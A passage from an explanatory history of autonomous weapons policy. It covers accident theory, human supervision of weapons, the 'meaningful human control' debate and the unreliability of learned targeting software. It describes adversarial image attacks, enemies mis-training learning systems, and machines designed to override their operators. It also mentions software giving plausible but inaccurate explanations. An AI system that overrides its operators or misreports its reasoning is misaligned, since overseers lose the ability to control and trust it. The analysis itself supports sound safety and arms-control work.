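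Scharre pointed out that people rarely all make the same mistake in the same way. If 50 human gunners fired the same 150 shots, and each shot had an independent 1 per cent chance of being aimed at a wrong target, they would make an average of 1.5 mistakes per battle and rarely more than five. The drones would have the same average if they had a fault that appeared in only one battle in a hundred but made every shot wrong. They would look perfect in the other 99 battles, but in the one with the fault they might destroy much of their own side's convoy.

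An army therefore has a selfish reason to worry about such weapons, besides the risk to civilians. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* likewise describes fast-moving friendly fire as an incentive for militaries to keep humans in the decision chain.

### Are accidents inevitable?

Scharre doubted that engineers could find every such fault before a war. He cited estimates that software makers leave 15 to 50 errors in every 1,000 lines of code, and that rigorous testing can reduce this to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even those lower rates would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would probably be harmless. But when eight F-22 fighters first flew across the Pacific, a fault that testing had missed shut down their computers as they crossed the international date line.

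He also drew on Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who developed the theory of normal accidents in the 1980s. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled if one failure quickly leads to the next, leaving people little time to step in. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the way the system is built, even if they are rare.

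His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut down two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid its indicator light. A second valve opened to relieve the pressure and stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. Each fault was simple, but the operators could not see how the faults interacted, and they needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

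Other researchers are more optimistic. They study high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres, which run dangerous systems with few accidents. These organisations train constantly, look for small errors and learn from near misses. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is one example. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. It started SUBSAFE after losing the USS Thresher in 1963. By 2003, when an admiral gave these figures to Congress, it had lost only one more, which the programme had not certified.

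At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years. Better designs may explain part of the improvement, but the record is strong evidence that a determined organisation can make a complex machine much safer. It does not disprove Perrow's theory, which allows accidents to be very rare. A weakness of the theory is that it gives no accident rate, so a defence minister cannot use it to judge whether to expect a disaster next year or in the next century.

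Scharre thought it would be impossible to hold every user of autonomous weapons to SUBSAFE's standards. Submariners are a small, specialised group, and even among them, Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents than American ones. Autonomous weapons could spread to many armies, some of them careless. Submarines have enemies too, but the hazards they face from the sea are not deliberate. Autonomous weapons would face enemies who were trying to make them fail, for example by learning how they react and then tricking them.

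### Can a human operator contain the damage?

Scharre proposed keeping a person involved as a fail-safe wherever possible. He described an American crew over Serbia in 1999 steering a bomb by camera towards a suspected radar. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, they turned the bomb into an empty field. An automatic weapon could have done this only if its designers had programmed it to look for churches.

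Human approval can also work at high speed. The American C-RAM system shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases. Its computer tracks friendly aircraft and marks the airspace around them as off limits to fire, and a person then confirms each target. The computer handles the tasks it does better than people, and the person can still catch a situation that its designers missed. Scharre added that this works only if the armed forces train operators to take an active part. Otherwise, human control is nominal, as it was for the Patriot crews.

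Researchers at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) were less confident. In April 2016 one of them, John Borrie, gave a talk on the dangers of weapons that do not behave as their designers and operators intended. In *Unintentional risks*, Borrie (2016) asked whether anyone had systematically mapped these dangers. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) explored the question further. It used the Pentagon's definition of failure word for word but drew a much more cautious conclusion from it.

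UNIDIR argued that a human supervisor can make a system more complicated without making it safer. Adding a backup, whether a person or a second computer, creates new connections that can fail, and people may take more risks because they think the backup will save them. Operators may also poorly understand what the machine is doing and have too little time to find out. If an accident follows, they may become scapegoats for a system they could not reasonably have understood. Commanders also have priorities besides safety. A commander might order radio silence to surprise an enemy and give up the ability to stop the weapon.

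This is a good argument against relying on supervision alone, but it does not show that removing the supervisor would be safer. Scharre noted that people were able to halt the Patriot batteries after each mistake. A Patriot that nobody could stop might have shot down more friendly aircraft, since the conditions behind the Tornado shooting could easily have recurred.

Supporters of autonomous weapons can also reply that armies can contain a failure by testing the weapon, limiting where and how long it operates, and giving operators a reliable way to stop it. Limits have an advantage over testing because they work even against faults nobody has imagined. If the army in the earlier example flew only ten drones at a time, with two missiles each, a shared fault could cause at most 20 wrong attacks. If it also kept the drones over an area with no friendly troops or civilians, there might be no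 wrong attacks at all.

Scharre accepted much of this for simple weapons in controlled settings. The crew of a ship's defensive gun can physically disable it, but someone supervising a distant drone depends on software and a radio link. The fault or hacker that makes the drone malfunction might disable those too. Limits can also put an army at a disadvantage. An army limited to ten drones could lose to an enemy that flies 50, so a commander under pressure will want to relax the rule. The 2012 directive required limits on time, but not on area, ammunition or the number of identical weapons in use at once.

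UNIDIR suggested that governments could go further and prohibit autonomous weapons, or suspend their introduction until there were agreed safety standards. Anyone who wanted to introduce one would have to prove it safe. UNIDIR admitted that this was unlikely to happen. The Pentagon also required developers to provide evidence of safety, but its own officials judged that evidence and could waive most of the requirements.

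### The review that no weapon had needed

In 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", the directive's most demanding safeguard. Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or any that did had received a waiver.

The United States had for decades used autonomous defensive systems that were exempt from review, so the statement does not show that it had no autonomous weapons. The directive could have worked without any reviews, since a developer who wanted to avoid one could have redesigned a weapon so that a human selected its targets. Unclear procedures may also have prevented reviews. Scharre recalled that, under the original directive, it was not always clear how to start the process or whom to ask.

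The directive also did not cover early research. In 2023 Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, said it did not apply to laboratory work or field experiments, and the most advanced American projects were still at that stage. A weapon could therefore be years into its design before senior officials had to consider it.

The statement shows that as of 2019 the three officials had not yet applied their criteria to a real weapon. They had not had to decide how much human judgment was "appropriate" or how many unintended engagements were too many. By January 2023 the Pentagon was less forthcoming. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said that when her group asked whether any weapon had been through the review, officials replied that they could not comment on specific weapons.

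## The rise of "meaningful human control", 2013–2020

The Pentagon's directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and left American officials to decide what was appropriate. Five months later, Article 36's *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) proposed a rule that the group hoped would bind every government, under which people would have to keep "meaningful human control" over every individual attack. The rule included a ban on fully autonomous armed robots, which Article 36 already supported. A small British organisation named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, Article 36 helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations.

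The paper responded to a contradiction in British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a doctrine note from the UK Ministry of Defence (2011) had described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who can authorise an attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without asking anyone. It thought this would be entirely legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly. Both statements could be true only if "human control" meant very little. Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets some of the parameters of a weapon's mission, so a promise of human control alone does not rule out any weapon.

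Article 36 also objected that the ministry's note treated the legal rules of distinction and proportionality as difficult problems that artificial intelligence might solve within 15 years. It argued that proportionality requires a moral judgment, so it is not a problem software could solve. It added that choosing to obey the law has value only for someone who could choose to break it, and nobody would want a weapon with that freedom. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon still chooses whether to obey the law, so the argument is strongest against long missions in which the commander cannot know what the weapon will encounter.

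### What people would have to do

A ban on a kind of machine needs a definition of the machine, and diplomats could not agree on one. A rule about human conduct can apply to any machine. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to diplomats, combined the two approaches by describing fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Campaigners and researchers proposed several elements of that control:

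- Information: Article 36 wanted operators and planners to know enough about the target area, the reason for attacking a particular object, the aims of the mission and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.
- Action: a person would have to take a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to answer for the outcome.
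- Time to think: the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics, added in 2014 that a commander needs time to consider the target and the likely harm.
- Ability to intervene: ICRAC also wanted a rapid way to suspend or abort the attack.
- Limits on time and area: UNIDIR included these in its own 2014 study of control, and Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, a US Air University paper, proposed a test of time, geography and discernment.
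- Predictable technology: Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), wanted the technology itself to be predictable, reliable and transparent.

A positive step by a person was not enough without the other elements. Article 36 (2015) wrote in a briefing for members of Parliament that control had to mean more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". The term "meaningful human control" was therefore aimed at nominal control as well as at machines that act alone.

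### Would a catapult pass?

Paul Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who later joined the Pentagon, thought the campaigners' standards were too strict. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), they noted that some people used the phrase to mean a design principle that would help armies obey existing law, while others meant a new legal rule, under which a weapon could comply with every existing rule and still be illegal.

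Horowitz and Scharre asked what problems would remain if a weapon complied with the law. They found three in the campaigners' writing: the responsibility gap, a loss of moral responsibility for killing, and the risk that a malfunctioning weapon would attack many wrong targets. They thought any useful definition of meaningful human control had to address all three.

Horowitz and Scharre's main objection was that a strict definition would outlaw weapons that almost everyone accepts. ICRAC wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. Horowitz and Scharre replied that commanders had lacked this since at least the invention of the catapult, and that no one could abort an attack even after throwing a rock. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide and must rely entirely on sensors and computers, yet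 they considered the pilot to be in control.

Horowitz and Scharre illustrated a lack of meaningful control with a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing about the attack. By contrast, a pilot firing a missile uses a computer's information, together with knowledge of the missile and the situation, to judge whether firing is lawful. They concluded that meaningful control requires informed and conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, and a properly designed and tested weapon with trained operators.

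They were right that "full" awareness is an impossible standard. The rock example is a weaker argument against requiring an abort switch, because a rock lands within seconds, close to where the thrower aimed it. Circumstances have much longer to change while a munition searches for two hours. A sensible rule could require a way to stop weapons that act for a long time without requiring one for shells.

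Horowitz and Scharre also relied heavily on existing practice to judge what is acceptable. If every weapon in common use has to pass their test, it cannot show that one of them is badly controlled. They wrote that defensive systems had operated for decades without raising significant questions of legality or appropriateness, but in a footnote they cited the Patriot shootings as a real case of the accountability problem. Their training requirement does help identify poor control, since Patriot's crews would have failed it in 2003. In a statement that April, their think tank, CNAS (2015), took no position on whether the CCW should adopt the concept.

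### What the user does not know

By 2016 the ICRC saw broad agreement among governments that people must keep "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control, but less clarity about how much control or what kind. Its joint report on that question with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), identified "loss of control over the use of force" as the central concern.

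According to the report, people can lose control of an autonomous weapon even when it works perfectly, because the person who activates it does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. That person may then be unable to make judgments the law requires, such as whether a house is still a military target after the soldiers inside have left.

At a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, experts disagreed about whether better technology could remove this difficulty. Some thought that a sophisticated enough weapon would need less control by its user during an attack. Others thought that the law requires human judgment no matter how good the weapon becomes. Boulanin and colleagues found that both groups still accepted the same practical measures: controls on the weapon, controls on the environment, and control through interaction between people and the machine. UNIDIR (2022) later described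 the three as widely accepted limits on autonomous weapons.

### Three kinds of control over one munition

The loitering munition that killed the bus passengers in the earlier example had two hours to search a square ten kilometres wide. Its crew could have controlled it more tightly by limiting it to a square two kilometres wide and 20 minutes, which would have cut the search area from 100 square kilometres to four. If there were on average one civilian vehicle per square kilometre, civilian vehicles would have been exposed to the munition for 100 × 2 = 200 vehicle-hours under the original plan, and about 4 × ⅓ = 1.3 under the tighter one. The crew could also have chosen a narrower target description, listed protected buildings that the munition must not strike, and set it to destroy itself safely when its time ran out.

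Controls on the environment would keep the bus away from the munition. The army could close the road, put up barriers and warnings, or wait until the last bus had passed. Navies similarly declare exclusion zones for civilian ships. But an army can rarely close a road behind enemy lines, and people may ignore a warning or never receive it. Boulanin and colleagues stressed that such measures do not release commanders from their legal duty to judge the attack.

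Interaction between people and the machine would mean a video link, an operator watching it, and a working abort command. A working paper by the ICRC (2019) specified that the operator needs enough time to intervene and the means to do so. It also warned that supervision is not a complete safeguard, because operators can be subject to automation bias, poor situational awareness and a "moral buffer", the tendency to feel less responsible for harm done through a machine.

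One supervisor may not be enough either. Boulanin and colleagues cited a staffing formula from two robotics researchers, Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1

The extra person is a safety officer. If each munition counts as one vehicle with one payload, a single munition needs three people and a group of ten needs 21. This rule of thumb comes from robotics research and is not a legal standard, but it suggests that proper supervision could use up much of the labour that autonomy saves.

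The controls can partly replace one another. If the enemy is likely to jam the video link, the crew can shorten the search and choose an emptier area. The controls also make the weapon less useful, since a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour would cross the smaller square in two minutes. Boulanin and colleagues asked for "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects, but a commander cannot tell from that standard whether 20 minutes is short enough. Still, an inspector could check a limit of 20 minutes or four square kilometres, unlike a general promise of human control.

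### The American objection

In August 2018 the United States submitted *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* to the expert group, which called the emphasis on human control a "misplaced focus". In the American view, weapons should do what commanders and operators intend, and control matters only as one way to achieve this.

The paper distinguished control over a weapon from judgment about using force. An operator might control every part of a weapon but approve its recommendations by reflex, exercising almost no judgment. Automating simple tasks, by contrast, might leave the operator more time to think. The paper's best example of less control producing a better result was a US Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

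Article 36 had used almost the same example of reflexive approval, so the two sides agreed that nominal control is worth little. They disagreed about whether international law should set a minimum. The United States thought new technology would soon make any such standard obsolete. The limits that Boulanin and colleagues proposed on area, time and type of target are a good answer to this objection, because they do not depend on a particular technology.

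Designers can also anticipate intentions more easily in the aircraft example than in most attacks, because pilots almost always want to avoid the ground. A commander who wants to destroy rocket launchers may have no intention about a bus that nobody expected. The American paper recognised part of this problem, saying that even an attack on an authorised target could be unintended if the situation had changed, for example because of a ceasefire. Preventing such an attack requires either a way to communicate with the weapon or a short limit on how long it operates, both of which campaigners also wanted.

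The paper argued that weapons with autonomous functions had often increased control over force. This is convincing for a Javelin missile, which homes in on a target that a soldier has picked, but less so for a weapon that searches for its own targets. In later comments, the United States (2020) said that autonomy could be used to select specific targets that the commander "did not know of" when activating the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues had called this situation the core problem, but the United States held that a commander who had chosen the type of target and the area could still be exercising judgment.

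The American research organisation CNA (2018) drew on recent US operations to argue that diplomats should focus on outcomes rather than processes such as human control. The criticism is fair, because a person can follow every step of a process and still kill civilians. But nobody knows the outcome until after the attack, and a rule about time or information can prevent an attack from starting.

### Definitions that put the danger far away

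The British government promised human control while defining autonomous weapons so narrowly that none existed. The 2011 doctrine note said that an autonomous system must be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and able to choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. Such systems would "in effect, be self-aware" and understand a situation as well as a person does. A system that followed rules without such understanding counted as automated, however complex the rules.

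The UK Ministry of Defence kept this definition in its 2017 doctrine. It added that fully autonomous weapons were unlikely in the near future, that commanders and politicians would probably not want them, and that Britain had no intention of developing them. That promise committed Britain to little, because the British definition excluded some weapons that others call autonomous. The Harpy, for example, meets the ICRC's and the Pentagon's definitions of an autonomous weapon, but would count as automated in Britain because it follows stored instructions. The ministry also promised to keep automated weapons under human control, but it described that control mainly as having a person set the limits of the automatic mode.

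Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* objected that computers could keep choosing targets as long as nobody claimed they "understood" the operator's intent. In 2018 a House of Lords committee called the UK definition "clearly out of step" with the rest of the world and asked the government to change it within eight months, according to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*. The ministry eventually withdrew the doctrine. Tom Watts, who had studied air-defence systems with Ingvild Bode, later urged Parliament not to revive the definition. His *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* endorsed the criticisms that it set a technical bar that might be unattainable and differed from other states' definitions.

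China's 2018 definition was narrow for another reason. Elsa Kania, a specialist in Chinese military strategy, listed the five characteristics it required in a Lawfare article, *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018). The weapon had to be lethal, operate without human intervention during the entire task, and be impossible to stop once started. It also had to kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn from its surroundings in ways that exceeded human expectations.

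This definition excludes any weapon that has an off switch or can tell soldiers from civilians. Few armies would want a weapon with all five characteristics, and existing law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks. A ban limited to such weapons would therefore have restricted China very little. That April, Chinese diplomats said they wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. On the same day, the Chinese air force published details of a competition for autonomous drone swarms.

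Kania's evidence fits either of the two motives she suggested for China. She suspected that it wanted to keep its options open while putting pressure on the United States. She also thought that its military had its own reasons to avoid uncontrollable weapons, because its commanders prefer centralised control and hesitate to trust even human subordinates with much freedom.

The British definition described a machine more capable than any that existed, and the Chinese one described a machine too dangerous for its owner. Both treated loss of control as a problem of future machines in which humans could not intervene, and so left out cases where air-defence crews had already approved the wrong targets.

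### The eleven principles of 2019

The UN Group of Governmental Experts (2018) listed ten possible guiding principles for autonomous weapons. It added another, on interaction between people and machines, in 2019, and the CCW's member states endorsed all 11 that November. In shortened form they are:

1. International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapon systems, including autonomous ones.
2. Humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons throughout a weapon's life, because accountability cannot pass to machines.
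3. Interaction between people and machines should ensure that weapons comply with the law, and its form may vary with the weapon and the situation.
4. States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using these weapons, including through a responsible chain of human command and control.
5. States must review the legality of new weapons.
6. Those who develop or acquire the weapons should consider physical security, hacking, false data, theft by terrorists and the weapons' spread.
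7. Designers, testers and users should assess and reduce the risks.
8. States should consider how the technology could help them to obey the law.
9. Policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human.
10. Policies should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
11. The CCW is an appropriate forum for the subject and seeks to balance military necessity against humanitarian concerns.

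The sixth principle deals with seizure and the seventh with malfunction. The second and fourth rule out blaming a machine but do not specify who should be convicted when nobody was reckless. None of the principles mentions automated forces provoking each other. The word "control" appears only in the familiar military phrase "command and control". Under the third principle, each government may choose the form of human involvement.

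The principles were not binding, whereas the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) had asked states in April 2018 to propose wording on meaningful human control and finish a treaty by the end of 2019. By the campaign's count, 26 states then supported a ban, but the United States, Russia, Israel, France and Britain had rejected one. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, observed that there was consensus on human responsibility but not on what makes control meaningful.

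### Why the wording spread

In *Lost Causes* (2014), the American political scientist Charli Carpenter argued that a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers for international campaigns, and that they favour causes that suit their existing work and look winnable. ICRAC's academics had warned about armed robots since 2009, but the subject sounded like science fiction and had no clear victims. It gained much more attention after Human Rights Watch adopted it in 2012. Carpenter's research was about the cause as a whole, but it also helps to explain why the phrase "meaningful human control" succeeded. Human control over attacks was a familiar subject for organisations that worked on the law of war, and they could discuss it without predicting how robots would develop.

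Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two political scientists in Germany, compared the campaign with earlier ones against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, they argued that the older campaigns were a poor model because a treaty can name a recognisable object such as a landmine, whereas autonomy is a function that software can add to many kinds of weapon. They therefore recommended a positive duty to keep human control. They also advised campaigners to rely more on human dignity than on the claim that the weapons are indiscriminate, which better technology might weaken, and to consider a forum other than the CCW. Sauer had a stake in the debate, having presented ICRAC's strict standards to diplomats in 2014, but the diplomats' long struggle to define the weapon supports the argument about how to word a treaty.

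The phrase also spread because governments could reword it. Article 36 itself said that words such as "significant", "appropriate" or "necessary" could replace "meaningful". Boulanin and colleagues listed three adjectives and six nouns in use among diplomats, enough for 18 versions of the phrase. Even Britain, which had resisted an international requirement, later said that weapons that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable, according to the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *New UK position on autonomous weapons*.

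The flexibility of the term "meaningful human control" kept states with incompatible policies in the same discussion and shifted their attention to the people using the weapons. It also let governments endorse human involvement without changing any weapon or procedure, and it left negotiators still arguing over what control to require in their drafts of 2024 to 2026.

Even "individual attacks", the most concrete part of Article 36's original wording, was open to interpretation. Boulanin and colleagues held that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, because everyone in its area who fits the target description is then in danger. Others said it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. If a munition finds four launchers in two hours, the whole flight could be one attack under a single human decision on the first view, but four attacks that each require a decision on the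 second. Article 36 accepted that one attack might include several targets, but said control would stop being meaningful if the weapon went on to other targets that needed fresh consideration.

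## Learning systems and unpredictability, 2016–2023

Proposals for meaningful human control assumed that somebody could predict what a weapon would do. While diplomats debated the phrase, armed forces were starting to adopt software that learns its behaviour from examples, which made prediction harder. Matthias had described the difficulty in 2004, using the example of an imaginary Mars rover. By 2016 such software was recognising faces and speech in consumer products, and defence scientists had to decide how far they could trust it in weapons.

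### From written rules to training data

The rules that led a Patriot battery to mistake a British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, but investigators could read them and programmers could narrow them. Deep learning, the method behind most advances in AI since about 2012, produces no such readable rules. Developers collect many correctly labelled examples, such as photographs marked "launcher" or "bus", and a training program adjusts a neural network until its answers mostly match the labels.

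A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and typically passes on the total only if it is positive:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

output = max(0, z)

In the first layer, the inputs (x) are the pixel values, and each later layer works on the outputs of the one before. At first, the weights produce useless answers. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times over the whole set of examples.

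The finished network may be very accurate, but nobody can tell from its weights what it will do with a new picture. JASON is a group of independent scientists who advise the US government. Its *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) put the number of weights in the millions or billions, and warned that two networks trained differently for the same job would probably disagree in rare cases. Test results for one network are therefore weak evidence about another, even if both perform equally well on average.

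A network can also fail in unfamiliar conditions, because it learns whatever separates the labels in its training examples, including accidents of how the examples were collected. If every launcher in the photographs stood on sand and every bus on tarmac, the network might learn to tell sand from tarmac. It would then do well on test photographs from the same collection but would likely mistake a bus on a desert track for a launcher.

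An enemy can also mislead a network. JASON gave the example of a network that correctly identified a photograph of a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. Researchers calculated how to change each pixel slightly so that the network would give a different answer. The altered picture still looked like a panda to people, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

Such tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million values. Suppose a unit multiplies each value by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can raise the values with positive weights by 0.007 and lower the others by the same amount. Every change then raises the total, by 3,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.007 = 21 altogether. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel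 out and typically shift the total by only about 0.01, so a test with ordinary grainy pictures would be unlikely to reveal the weakness.

The panda experiment was easier than deceiving a weapon, because the researchers had access to the network and could change individual pixels. An enemy would usually have to alter a real object, which the weapon might see from any direction and in any light. But in 2017 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that physical deception was also possible by printing a plastic turtle that a network classified as a rifle from most angles.

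Updates can also introduce new failures. When developers retrain a network to recognise a new decoy, they may change weights that it also uses to recognise buses. The 2012 directive already required regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a software change to check that nothing has got worse. Engineers can often show that a change to conventional code affects only a few functions, but retraining may alter the whole network, and repeating the old tests will find only the kinds of failure they were designed to detect.

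### What 300 successful trials prove

If a munition's recognition software has a true failure rate of p, the chance that an army sees no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1 per cent, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so the software would pass the whole test about one time in 20.

To find the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, testers can set the chance at 5 per cent and solve for p:

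(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

They can then say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit.

A misidentification rate of 1 per cent could still be disastrous. Across the 41,000 coalition sorties of the 2003 Iraq campaign, it would have meant 410 misidentified aircraft. To show that the rate was below one in 4,000, the army would need about 12,000 trials without a failure.

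The trials also have to be independent. If the army used only ten vehicles and filmed each one 30 times in nearly the same way, the 300 results might give little more information than ten trials. Ten trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 26 per cent.

Even 12,000 independent trials apply only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose the software mistakes ordinary farm trucks for launchers 0.5 per cent of the time. The enemy discovers that a certain pattern of netting makes it do so 90 per cent of the time, and covers half the trucks in the valley. The new failure rate is:

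(0.5 × 90%) + (0.5 × 0.5%) ≈ 45%

The original result still holds for trucks without netting, but the enemy has changed the mix of trucks the munition encounters. More trials with ordinary trucks would not have revealed the problem. A pattern that occurs by chance once in a million trucks will almost certainly not appear in 12,000 trials, but an enemy who finds it can use it every day.

The army can retrain the software to ignore the netting, but the 300 trials tested the old version. If it updates the software every week and wants the same confidence each time, it needs 15,600 trials a year, and the enemy may already be trying another pattern. Simulation can supply many of those trials cheaply if it represents the battlefield accurately enough.

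### What the Pentagon's advisers believed

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) recognised much of this problem, although it mainly urged the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster. It predicted that learning systems would "outgrow their initial verification and validation", the checks that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose. It called the Pentagon's existing methods inadequate for software that learns, partly because the right answer might change as the software gained experience.

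The board wanted testing to continue throughout a system's life. Engineers would run thousands of simulated cases, then use field trials to check that the simulation matched reality at the edges of the system's abilities. Independent "red teams" would play the enemy from the start of design. Red teams address the netting problem better than more random trials would, because they look for weaknesses on purpose, though they may miss the one the enemy finds. The board proposed trying the new methods on logistics software first, since experienced staff can easily judge a supply plan.

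Another proposal was to give operators a record of each machine's training and experience, much like a soldier's service record. This would help an officer avoid sending a machine trained in deserts into a city. But a soldier's record helps predict performance because people tend to carry skills from one situation to another in familiar ways. A neural network with an excellent record may fail on an image that any soldier would recognise, and after an update its record may be a poor guide to how it will behave.

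The board also warned that an enemy could "mis-train" a system that learned during use. For example, an enemy might drive launchers past a surveillance drone for weeks without firing them, until the drone learned to treat them as harmless. The enemy would be redirecting the system without breaking into it, so this would be a form of seizure that encryption would not prevent.

The board noted in the study that designers might let a machine override its operator to protect people, or when its instructions contradicted each other. It found it curious that people would then describe the machine as "out of control", a phrase it considered "literally correct, but emotionally loaded". An intended override is not a malfunction, but the operator has still lost control and, with a learned system, may have no quick way to tell the override from a fault.

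JASON was more sceptical about the technology. It said deep learning was weak on what engineers call the "ilities", including reliability, maintainability, accountability and verifiability. Software had begun as a craft, then become a commercial product and only later, in some areas, a proper engineering discipline. JASON placed deep learning early in the commercial stage and thought the nature of neural networks might make the move to engineering discipline intrinsically difficult.

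JASON suggested that the Pentagon make a neural network one part of a larger system, with other parts supervising it. A munition might use a network to find possible launchers, for example, while a separate program with fixed rules barred any strike outside a marked area. Engineers could test the area limit thoroughly even if they could not fully explain the network. But the limit would not protect a bus inside the area that the network mistook for a launcher, so such a design reduces the harm from the network's errors but does not prevent them.

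The Pentagon had also asked JASON about artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that could perform any task a person can. JASON saw no sign of a revolution in that field and recommended only a modest research budget. It said autonomous weapons were "not even a small step" towards machines that set their own goals. It also reported that most computer scientists considered warnings of an existential threat "at best uninformed". It attributed part of the public's fear to the word "autonomous", which can mean either having free will or following complicated rules.

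These views were common among AI researchers at the time. JASON qualified them by noting that successes in AI kept shifting the boundary between narrow and general intelligence. It said that machines could not yet, for example, discuss whether a passer-by in a photograph would tip a street musician. General-purpose models can now discuss such pictures and work through long tasks in many fields. The forecast has held up much less well than the warning about reliability, a problem researchers have still not solved.

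### "Governable", predictable and explainable

In February 2020 the defence secretary adopted five ethical principles requiring AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. To be governable, an AI system must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had proposed wording in 2019 that mentioned unintended escalation, but the final version covered unintended behaviour of any kind.

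The principle was broader than the 2012 directive's concern with losing control to "unauthorized parties". It applies whether the behaviour comes from a coding error, misleading data or a goal that nobody meant the system to learn. But an operator can switch a system off only after noticing that something is wrong, and the system's confidence score may not reveal the error. The network that misclassified a panda as a gibbon did so with 99.3 per cent confidence. If a loitering munition makes the same kind of mistake, the operator may not notice until it explodes. The principle is more useful for a system that acts repeatedly, such as a drone with several missiles, because stopping it after the first error can prevent more.

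UNIDIR tried to clarify what people would need to know about such systems. Its researcher Arthur Holland Michel wrote *The Black Box, Unlocked*, which came out during a session of the UN expert group in September 2020, according to *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* explained that governments had not established how much predictability and understandability the law required, or how to measure either.

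Understandability is how well a particular person can grasp why a system does what it does. A system can be understandable without being predictable, as with a landmine, where people know how it works but not who will step on it. The reverse is also possible. A neural network might give the same correct answer in thousands of similar trials, which makes it fairly predictable in those conditions, even though its developers cannot explain the answer. The kind of understanding needed also depends on the person's role, and differs between an engineer, a commander and an operator with eight seconds to decide.

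Holland Michel published *Known Unknowns*, a study of data problems, in 2021. Combat data may be incomplete, poor in quality or false, and may differ from the data used in training. Developers can know that such problems will cause failures without knowing which failures or when. This is a good reason to limit where an army uses a weapon instead of waiting for a perfect test.

Campaigners wanted a legal rule requiring that weapons' decisions be explainable. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* pointed out that civilian law already required explanations for some automated decisions, and argued that a similar requirement for weapons would prohibit certain kinds of system. It would also help investigators after an attack. However, an explanation is useful only if it is accurate, and software can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with what its network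 computed.

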